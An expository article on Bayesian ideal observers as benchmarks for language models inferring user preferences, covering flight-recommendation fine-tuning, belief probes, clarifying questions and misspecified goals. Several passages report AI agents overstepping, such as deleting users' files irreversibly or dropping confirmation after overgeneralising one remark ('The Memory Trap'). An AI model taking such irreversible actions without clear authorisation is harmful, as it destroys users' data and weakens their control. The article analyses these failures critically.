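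The other control tested whether the model benefits mainly from the assistant's correct prior. When the Bayesian Assistant started from Gemma's prior about users, its student reached 71 percent instead of 76. When it started from the opposite prior, the student reached 66 percent, which was still better than training on true choices.

Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from adding training examples. This counts against noise as the whole explanation, because if noise were the only problem, more conversations should help a model trained on true choices. However, they don't report this result separately for the two methods.

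Learning the user's preferences and learning to recommend flights were also partly separate. Gemma trained only to state the Bayesian Assistant's best estimate of the weights reached 79 percent when the researchers calculated recommendations from its estimates, but 55 percent when it recommended flights itself. Training on both the estimates and the recommendations brought its own recommendations to 78 percent.

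### Hotels, shopping and real travellers

The trained models also did better on tasks they had not practised. In one, they chose hotels described by distance, price, rating and amenities. In another, they chose real products from their text descriptions. The table gives accuracy after five rounds of each.

| Model and task | Untrained | Trained on true flight choices | Trained on flight guesses |
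|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Llama, hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen, hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Gemma, shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Llama, shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen, shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Hotels resemble flights closely, so shopping is the better test of a general skill. Shopping has no Bayesian Assistant, because nobody can list everything a shopper might want. Models trained directly on shopping conversations reached 81 to 84 percent, so the flight training only partly transferred. Qwen's three-point advantage from the guesses could be due to chance.

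In a test with real preferences, 500 people rated how much they cared about each flight feature and then made five choices, each among three flights. Their choices matched their ratings only 60 percent of the time, and the Bayesian Assistant and the models trained on its guesses were less accurate than with simulated users. The untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve as they saw more choices. Much of their early success came from their priors, since most people want cheap flights. Untrained Gemma's accuracy was 37 percent on the full set of simulated users, but about 60 percent on those whose weights matched real participants' weights.

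The models trained on guesses improved with each choice and outperformed both the models trained on true choices and the Bayesian Assistant. The assistant is not an ideal observer for these people because it assigns equal probability to a taste for expensive flights and a taste for cheap ones, and it permanently rules out a person's weights after a single choice that doesn't fit them.

### Beliefs inside the model

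A model can recommend the same flights as the Bayesian Assistant without containing anything like its beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for such beliefs in the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. In the fifth round, the Gemma model trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84 percent of the time, and the one trained on true choices agreed 69 percent of the time.

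The two versions were about equally confident, giving their recommended flight average probabilities of 74 and 72 percent. Tsvilodub and colleagues call both more decisive than the Bayesian Assistant, whose figure is 46 percent. But that figure comes from a formula that turns the flights' scores into probabilities, not from the posterior predictive. It is far too low as a forecast of the user's choice, since the assistant is right 81 percent of the time. Judged by accuracy, the Gemma trained on guesses is about as confident as it should be, since it is right about 76 percent of the time. The other version is overconfident, since it is right only about 61 percent of the time.

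*Linear probes* are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. In the trained versions of Gemma, they could recover much of the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user from about layer 15 of 42 onward. They were more accurate for the version trained on guesses, and recovered almost nothing from untrained Gemma.

A belief that a probe can recover may still not affect the model's answer. The researchers therefore changed Gemma's beliefs and checked how its recommendations changed. They averaged Gemma's internal activity over 500 conversations in which the user clearly preferred, say, short flights, and blended this average into its activity at eight layers in new conversations. If Gemma uses the belief, its recommendation should change exactly when the Bayesian Assistant's would, given the same new belief. The score gives equal weight to cases where the recommendation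 should change and cases where it shouldn't, so a model that never changes its recommendation gets 0.5.

| Model that receives the belief | Belief taken from the same model | Belief taken from the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on guesses | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Trained on true choices | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Beliefs from the model trained on guesses helped the other model but didn't bring it up to 0.77, so the two models seem to differ both in their beliefs and in how they use them. The comparison somewhat favours the model trained on guesses, because the researchers chose the layers and the strength of the change to suit that model.

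To separate the models' beliefs more directly from how they use them, the researchers put the beliefs that the probes recovered into the Bayesian Assistant's rule for choosing a flight. Agreement with the assistant rose from 84 to 86 percent for the model trained on guesses and from 69 to 78 percent for the other model. The gap between the models shrank from 15 points to 8, which suggests that about half of the original gap comes from how they use their beliefs. This is a rough estimate, since a probe may combine information that the model itself never combines.

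The researchers also restricted which parts of the conversation Gemma could use. When it could use only the preceding round's feedback for each recommendation, as if it kept a running belief, agreement fell from 84 to 56 percent. When it could use all the earlier feedback directly for the last recommendation, agreement fell only to 68 percent. Gemma seems to rely more on combining the choices at the end than on updating after each one.

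The evidence that models act on these beliefs comes mostly from Gemma. Changing the beliefs had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, even though Bayesian teaching improved both models' recommendations.

### Learning from what users say

Users also describe what they want, and their wording can reveal more than their choice. The flight task originated in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), in which pairs of people played a booking game with eight flight features. One player knew the preferences and described the wanted flight, and the other had to book it. If the wanted flight is the only JetBlue flight and also the most expensive one, the choice alone can't show which feature mattered. But a user who calls it "the JetBlue flight" probably cares about the airline.

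Lin and colleagues assume that a message can either point to a flight or describe the user's preferences:

chance of the message = α × (chance of using it to point to the preferred flight) + (1 − α) × (chance of using it to describe the preferences)

Suppose that fans of JetBlue and fans of expensive flights are equally common. Both would say "the JetBlue flight" 40 percent of the time when pointing out this flight. When describing their preferences, JetBlue fans would say it 50 percent of the time and fans of expensive flights 2 percent. With α at one half, as in the paper, the overall probability of the message is 0.45 for a JetBlue fan and 0.21 for a fan of expensive flights, so the user is a JetBlue fan with probability 68 percent. The choice of flight alone would leave that probability at 50 percent.

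On new sets of three flights, the full model picked the right one 59.1 percent of the time. A version that used only the flight the message referred to scored 52.8 percent, and one that used only the description scored 57.8 percent. An observer given the exact values of three of the eight weights, and no information about the rest, scored 60.2 percent. The test used only the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so less articulate users would probably be harder to understand.

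Descriptions helped most when the model had seen only a few messages. People kept mentioning the same important features, while each new choice could provide evidence about all eight features. But real options can differ in thousands of ways, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that choices alone then reveal little about what mattered. It finds that language models can give reasonable verbal explanations of a choice, which suggests they have learned useful priors about what people care about.

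An assistant can also ask the user what they prefer. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a model compare the expected benefit of a question with the effort the user needs to answer it. In the worked example with two users left, recommending flight F gives an average score of −0.375. If the assistant first asks whether price matters, it can recommend D or E depending on the answer, which raises the average to −0.30. The assistant should ask if the user's effort in answering counts for less than this gain of 0.075.

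Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on flights, shopping, medical diagnosis and 20 Questions. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The model supplies the probabilities in this calculation, so if its estimates of a user's preferences are wrong, its estimates of which questions are worth asking may be wrong too.

### What the simulated user takes for granted

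The simulated users in the flight task never make mistakes, change their minds or want anything outside the four features. Their tastes as a group are also unusual, because all combinations of weights are equally common. Of the 624 users, 250 prefer expensive flights to cheap ones, including 100 who also prefer longer flights. A model that expects people to like cheap, short flights therefore scores lower on this task, although the same expectation would help it with real travellers.

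The user's choice also never depends on the assistant's recommendation. A real traveller who is offered flight F might accept it as good enough, and the choice would then be weaker evidence of their preferences than the assistant's likelihood function implies.

The scoring formula also rules out some ordinary preferences. Because it multiplies departure time by a weight, it can represent only users who want to leave as early as possible, want to leave as late as possible, or don't care. Suppose three flights differ only in leaving at 6 a.m., 10 a.m. and 10 p.m., and a traveller who likes mid-morning flights takes the one at 10 a.m. A user with a negative weight would have taken the 6 a.m. flight, and one with a positive weight would have taken the 10 p.m. flight. The Bayesian Assistant would therefore conclude that the traveller doesn't care about departure time and picked the 10 a.m. flight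 at random.

The same limitation could explain some of the mismatch between real people's choices and their ratings, which agreed only 60 percent of the time and which Qiu and colleagues treat as inconsistency in the participants. Someone who wants a mid-morning flight can't say so on a scale from "earlier" to "later", so they could choose consistently every time and still fail to match the formula.

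## What the ceiling leaves out about real users

The traveller who likes mid-morning flights breaks the Bayesian Assistant's assumption that its formula can express every user's taste. An ideal observer's score is a ceiling for models only if assumptions like this hold. The usual ones are that the user's goal is among those the observer considers, that the user behaves as the likelihood describes, that the goal stays the same, and that the observer has to guess because it cannot ask. An everyday request can break all of them, such as when a user tells an assistant that can move and delete files to "clean up this folder" without saying which of several hundred files should go.

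### When the real goal is missing

Suppose the assistant first watches the user keep or remove ten files by hand. Its list contains two equally likely goals, removing old files and removing large files, and it assumes that users make a mistake on one file in ten. The user is actually removing anything they can download again, which isn't on the list. By coincidence, "old" fits six of the ten decisions and "large" fits four.

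Each additional decision that fits multiplies the odds by nine, so the assistant becomes 99 percent sure that the user wants old files removed. But "old" is wrong for four files in ten, four times the assumed slip rate, and the posterior does not reflect this poor fit.

With a "none of these" option, a poor fit to all the listed tasks lowers their total probability. In the table, this option has a prior of 10 percent and models each decision as a coin toss.

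| Goal | Likelihood of the ten decisions | Posterior with two goals | Posterior with "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove old files | 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ = 0.000053 | 99% | 20% |
| Remove large files | 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁶ = 0.0000007 | 1% | 0.2% |
| None of these | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 | | 80% |

Including "none of these" does little harm when the list is right. If "old" had fitted nine of the ten decisions, the probability of "none of these" would have ended below 1 percent. The option can't show what the user wants, but it gives the assistant a reason to stop before it deletes anything.

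A coin toss is a weak rival, however. A wrong goal that fits more than about 73 percent of decisions will beat it no matter how many files the user sorts. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a more sensitive test. Their robot arm estimates a person's goal together with a number β that measures how closely the person's actions follow it:

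P(action | goal, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the action under that goal)

If β is zero, the person acts at random, and if it is very large, the person acts perfectly. In their example, a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's list contains no goal about distance from the table. The estimate of β is then low for every goal, and the robot infers from this that it doesn't understand the person. In the folder case, a wrong goal that fits 80 of 100 decisions would raise the estimated slip rate from 10 to 20 percent.

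A careless user could produce the same estimate. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a goal missing from its list for noise, especially when the list is long enough that some goal on it explains almost any single action. They expect that only much more varied input would expose the problem. They also tested the method only on arm movements with few possible goals.

### Goals and mistakes can look the same

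The likelihood also contains an assumption about how people pursue their goals. Suppose that a monthly reminder offers to delete the user's old files, and the user always presses "later". Several accounts fit this equally well:

| What the user wants | How the user pursues it |
|---|---|
| To keep the files | Competently |
| To be rid of the files | Badly, by putting it off |
| Nothing | By pressing "later" whatever the goal |
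| To press "later" | Perfectly |
| Never to press "later" | By always doing the opposite |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't rule out any goal. Their term *planner* means whatever turns a person's goal into behaviour, including the person's biases. For every possible goal, some planner produces exactly the behaviour observed. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

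Preferring the simplest account does not settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Applying the planner to the goal gives the behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The last three rows of the table come close to that minimum, since each needs only the behaviour and a few extra instructions. A sensible account is also about as simple as its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite goal and the opposite planner, because reversing both takes only a few more symbols.

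Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the account we would consider reasonable is longer than the strange ones because it has to specify how strong each human bias is in different situations. Like any argument from description length, theirs depends on a reasonable choice of language.

People still infer what others want all the time, and often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they can do this because they share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Every ideal observer contains an assumption of this kind, for example that users make a mistake on one file in ten, and it has to come from outside the data. A user's words are behaviour too, so even an assistant that asks users what they want has to assume that they mostly mean what they say.

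The commonest assumption is that people choose better options more often but make random errors:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

If the user presses "later" nine times in ten and β is 1, this formula implies that the user values keeping the files ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than deleting them. That is wrong for someone who wants the files gone but procrastinates, and every further month makes the observer surer of it, because more data averages out random errors but not systematic ones. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider adding known biases to the formula, and point out that the list of biases may be incomplete.

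False beliefs can also mislead an observer about what a user wants. A user may delete the only copy of a report because they wrongly remember backing it up. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models such a user as someone who acts sensibly on a faulty memory. An observer that doesn't account for faulty memory would conclude that the user didn't value the report.

#### What language models assume about people

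Language models seem to assume that people choose more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems with known human answers. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to what people did when the researchers told it that the choosers were monkeys.

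In the reverse task, the models inferred people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices, because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. A model's inference can therefore seem right to human judges but be wrong about the user. "Rational" has a narrow meaning in the gambling task, though. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $11 may simply dislike risk.

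These models date from 2024. Two newer studies measure how models themselves choose, which is a slightly different question. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models maximize expected gain unless told otherwise. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, a choice between a standard and a premium product. The average model picked the premium one more than twice as often when the prompt made the purchase sound like a treat or an upgrade. People also shift in that direction, and theory says they do so because they care less about price and more about quality. Only 26 percent of model and prompt combinations showed both changes. Neither study shows whether current models still expect users to be too rational.

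### Goals that change or form along the way

Suppose the user writes "archive the old files" and, a minute later, "actually, delete them". An observer that assumes a fixed goal and a slip in one message out of ten starts at 50 percent for archiving, rises to 90 percent after the first message, and returns to 50 percent after the second, because it weighs both messages equally. With the same slip rate but a 30 percent chance that the user changes their mind between messages, the observer gives deletion 82 percent, which is closer to how most people would read the exchange.

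Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested how well models keep up with a user's changing requests. They turned benchmark problems into conversations of up to seven messages. In these, a simulated user reveals a detail, revises one or switches to a related task, and does each of these twice. By the last message, the user has stated everything in the original problem, so a model that kept perfect track should lose no accuracy. The original score therefore serves as a ceiling that needs no prior. GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent. Some of the other losses have less to do with understanding the user. GPT 5.1 fell from 72 percent to zero on software repairs, where it easily used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message.

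#### Users who don't know yet

A revised goal exists before the user states it, but some preferences form only when the user sees an example. Someone who asks for a tidy folder may have no view on whether to sort it by date or by client until they see one version. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user like this. The simulated user starts with a broad wish, such as a poem about an animal, and can ask for a cat only after the assistant has brought up something close enough.

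Clarifying questions often fail with users who don't yet know what they want. When told to help simulated users discover what they wanted, Llama 3.1 8B mostly asked questions, and its score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0 percent. Qwen3 8B offered concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. The simulator's rules guarantee part of this result, since they prevent the user from answering an open question about an undiscovered wish. Better evidence comes from a study of 75 people, who were more satisfied and finished sooner with a model trained to help users discover what they want.

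The simulated user can only discover wishes it already had, and never drops one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of psychology suggesting that people often build their preferences on the spot. For example, a medical treatment appeals more when a doctor gives its survival rate rather than its mortality rate. After choosing between two options, people also tend to value the chosen one more, especially if their earlier preference was weak.

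This can undermine the score as well as the prior. If 70 percent of users accept whichever arrangement they see first, by date or by client, an assistant that always arranges by date will seem to guess right 70 percent of the time, and so will one that always arranges by client. Their scores partly measure their influence on the user. An ideal observer here would need probabilities for what the user will want after each action the assistant might take.

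#### Preferences as stored facts

Some critics object to the whole idea of inferring a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. For example, a user may be unable to say how many lost files a tidy folder is worth. An observer that needs a single number for how bad each error is would then lack an input. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging a general assistant by what a good assistant should do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

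*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who told an agent to delete one unimportant file without checking first. The agent saved a note that this user prefers action to confirmation "even for irreversible actions". Without such a note, an agent asked to remove a safety-relevant step from a storage system behaved unsafely in none of ten runs, and in the example shown it asked for confirmation. An ideal observer with a sensible likelihood would have recognized that one remark about one file is weak evidence about storage systems.

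That remedy is still Bayesian, and not every critic would reject it. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) argues that existing systems settle on a single interpretation too early, and recommends keeping several with probabilities that change over time. The objection about values without a common scale is harder to answer, because no update rule can supply a missing loss value.

### When a question is worth its cost

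Suppose the assistant has narrowed the folder request to two readings. There is a 0.7 probability that the user wants the old files deleted and a 0.3 probability that the user wants them archived. Deleting files the user wanted archived carries a loss of 100 units. Archiving files the user wanted deleted carries a loss of 5, since the user only has to delete them later.

Deleting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and archiving has one of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. The assistant should therefore archive, although the user probably wants deletion. A question certain to settle the matter would reduce the expected loss from 3.5 to zero, so the assistant should ask when the loss from interrupting the user is less than 3.5 units.

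| Probability that the user wants deletion | Cost of deleting | Cost of archiving | Best guess | Most a question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30 | 3.50 | Archive | 3.50 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4.50 | Archive | 4.50 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 | Archive | 4.75 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 4.95 | Delete | 1.00 |

The question becomes more valuable as the assistant grows more confident, up to about 95 percent, because archiving becomes more likely to be the wrong guess. An assistant that asks only when its confidence is low would ask at the wrong times.

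A question also helps much less if the answer is unreliable. If users misunderstand it one time in ten, an assistant that follows their answers has an expected loss of 0.03 × 100 + 0.07 × 5 = 3.35. Asking then reduces the expected loss by only 0.15 units, and archiving without asking would be better.

With real users, some wrong guesses do more harm than others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected reports of agents damaging files. Among the reports that mention whether the files could be recovered, 40 percent describe a permanent loss, total or partial. These reports can't show how often agents cause harm, but they do show that some of it is irreversible. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) links wording such as "clean up" to agents deleting source files. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) tested an agent with a similar request,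 in which a hurried user asks it to clear out a bloated directory by deleting "the large files". The paper recommends that agents ask before any irreversible step when a word like "large" is open to interpretation.

#### Letting the model do the calculation

The January 2026 study by Dong and colleagues had language models carry out this calculation. The model states its probabilities for what the user wants, then restates them for each possible answer to a question it could ask. To vary the stakes, the researchers mixed a game with 100 animals, worth 1 point for a right answer, and diagnoses from a list of 15 diseases, worth 10. In one comparison, a model using this method asked about a disease for several more rounds than one using a rule based on confidence alone.

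The method succeeded in 18 of 20 conditions, but that success doesn't extend to questions with a high cost. The table gives the rewards for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the mixed game. The researchers tuned the alternatives separately for each question cost, which gives the alternatives an advantage.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
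| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

In the last row, the model would have done better without asking any questions. This couldn't happen on average if its probabilities were accurate, because the method asks only when it expects a better result from asking. Unless the result is due to chance, Gemini overestimated how much its questions would help. The model also chose among questions with a fixed set of answers, which are easier to evaluate than the open-ended questions people usually ask.

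#### Hidden goals in planning problems

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026) tests language models on 500 generated planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each problem, the user has two to six goals but has told the model only some of them, and holds false beliefs about the starting situation. The model sees the real situation, the user's version of it, the stated goals and the plan the user expects. It has to name every goal without adding any.

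No model asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence that models never ask, since the researchers requested the goals directly. In a second run, they told each model to ask questions, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered as the user. The table gives the share of completed problems with a fully correct answer, before and after the questions.

| Domain | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
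| Blocksworld | 13% → 42% | 19% → 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% → 18% | 24% → 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% → 32% | 39% → 31% |
| Rovers | 22% → 21% | 52% → 37% |
| Satellite | 4% → 8% | 12% → 11% |

Asking questions more than tripled Gemma's score on Blocksworld but lowered Qwen's score in four of five domains. The answers couldn't make an ideal observer do worse on average if it knew how reliable they were, because it could always ignore them. After asking questions, both models more often added goals the user didn't have, and the share of Qwen's outputs with such goals rose from 11 to 36 percent.

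Some of this comes from the simulated user, which sometimes listed the hidden goals outright, leaving the model nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information, such as a claim that the stated goals were complete. The study therefore can't separate the effects of bad questions from those of bad answers. Guiomar and Torre (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, isolate the choice of what evidence to gather and find that extended reasoning improves it only modestly.

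### The case for simple ceilings

Tests that use sentences about museums or invented proteins are still useful, because the designer decides how ambiguous the evidence is. If the designer sets the probabilities of two readings at 0.7 and 0.3, a model that reports 0.98 is wrong, and the researcher doesn't have to consider whether the model has extra information about users. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) defend such tests on these grounds in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They add that a model that fails on fully specified problems should be trusted less on underspecified ones.

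Exact probabilities also let a researcher divide a bad decision into its causes:

total loss = loss from wrong beliefs + loss from not acting on those beliefs

In the folder example, deleting the files loses 26.5 units more than archiving them. Suppose two models both delete the files. The first reports a probability of 0.7 that the user wants this, which is correct, so the whole loss comes from ignoring how bad each mistake would be. The second reports 0.98, which would justify deletion if it were true, so the whole loss comes from its belief, and retraining it to weigh the consequences of mistakes would not help.

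When Sun and colleagues applied this division to problems with labelled data and stated costs, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no costly errors on the simplest ones. Without reasoning, it often chose an action that didn't follow from its stated probability. Even when the researchers gave it the probability, it picked the matching action only 87 to 90 percent of the time. They couldn't have found this by watching it tidy folders, because the right probability is unknown in that task.

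A simple ceiling also shows when a model fails to use evidence. In the flight task, Gemma's accuracy didn't change after four more choices, which is a failure under almost any assumption about what travellers want.

The prompts in Sun and colleagues' controlled study didn't explain how the data's features determine the outcome. When the researchers recalculated the reference using another plausible rule for this, the measured loss from wrong beliefs shrank. Some of what looked like bad inference may have been a reasonable guess about a missing instruction.

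### Checking a ceiling against users

An ideal observer with the wrong assumptions can predict worse than a model that always answers 50/50. Suppose the observer assigns deletion a probability of 70 percent, but only 40 percent of users who send this request want it. The observer's average log loss is then 1.25 bits, compared with 1 bit for the 50/50 model and 0.97 for a model that uses the true share. The reference in F-ICL, which predicted its own selected tasks worse than random keystrokes did, shows that this can happen even in a carefully built benchmark. Researchers should therefore test the ideal observer's predictions on real users before calling a score a ceiling.

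Logs of real requests are the easiest source to use. A researcher can collect the requests for which the observer assigns deletion a probability of about 70 percent and count how many of those users wanted it. With 100 such requests, the count should fall between about 61 and 79 if the observer is right. Labelling logs at scale is feasible, since *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a collection of 74,998 developer messages that other researchers labelled by intent.

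The labels should separate different kinds of failure, and *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) has a useful set of categories. Deleting files the user wanted archived is a misinterpretation, sorting by date for someone who works by client is an expectation mismatch, and emptying the recycle bin without being asked is an unsolicited action. A misinterpretation suggests that the observer gave two readings the wrong probabilities, while an unsolicited action may have nothing to do with inference.

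A lack of user corrections in a log is poor evidence that the assistant succeeded. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes simulated users who let an agent's wrong assumption stand. Real users may not notice the mistake. In the reports of damaged files that mention the user's awareness, 10 percent of users found out only later and 8 percent never did. If interviews showed that 60 percent of users correct a misreading, a correction rate of 12 percent in the logs would mean that the assistant misreads 20 percent of requests.

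Asking users directly avoids that problem, but a researcher should ask what the user meant before the assistant shows its result, because seeing a tidy folder may change the answer. The researcher should also pick requests at random, including those the assistant handled with confidence, since it would never flag a confident misreading. Some users will answer that they hadn't decided. An ideal observer whose list contains only finished goals can't represent that answer, so the share of users who give it measures how often such a list is the wrong kind of model.

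Researchers can also show the same request and folder to several annotators and ask each what the user wants. If they split seven to three, the request is ambiguous, and a benchmark with a single correct answer would be unfair. But ten annotators are too few to estimate the probability precisely, because a seven-to-three split is compatible with a true share for the majority answer anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Liu and colleagues' results suggest that annotators all assume people are sensible. They could therefore all agree that someone who keeps pressing "later" wants to keep the files.
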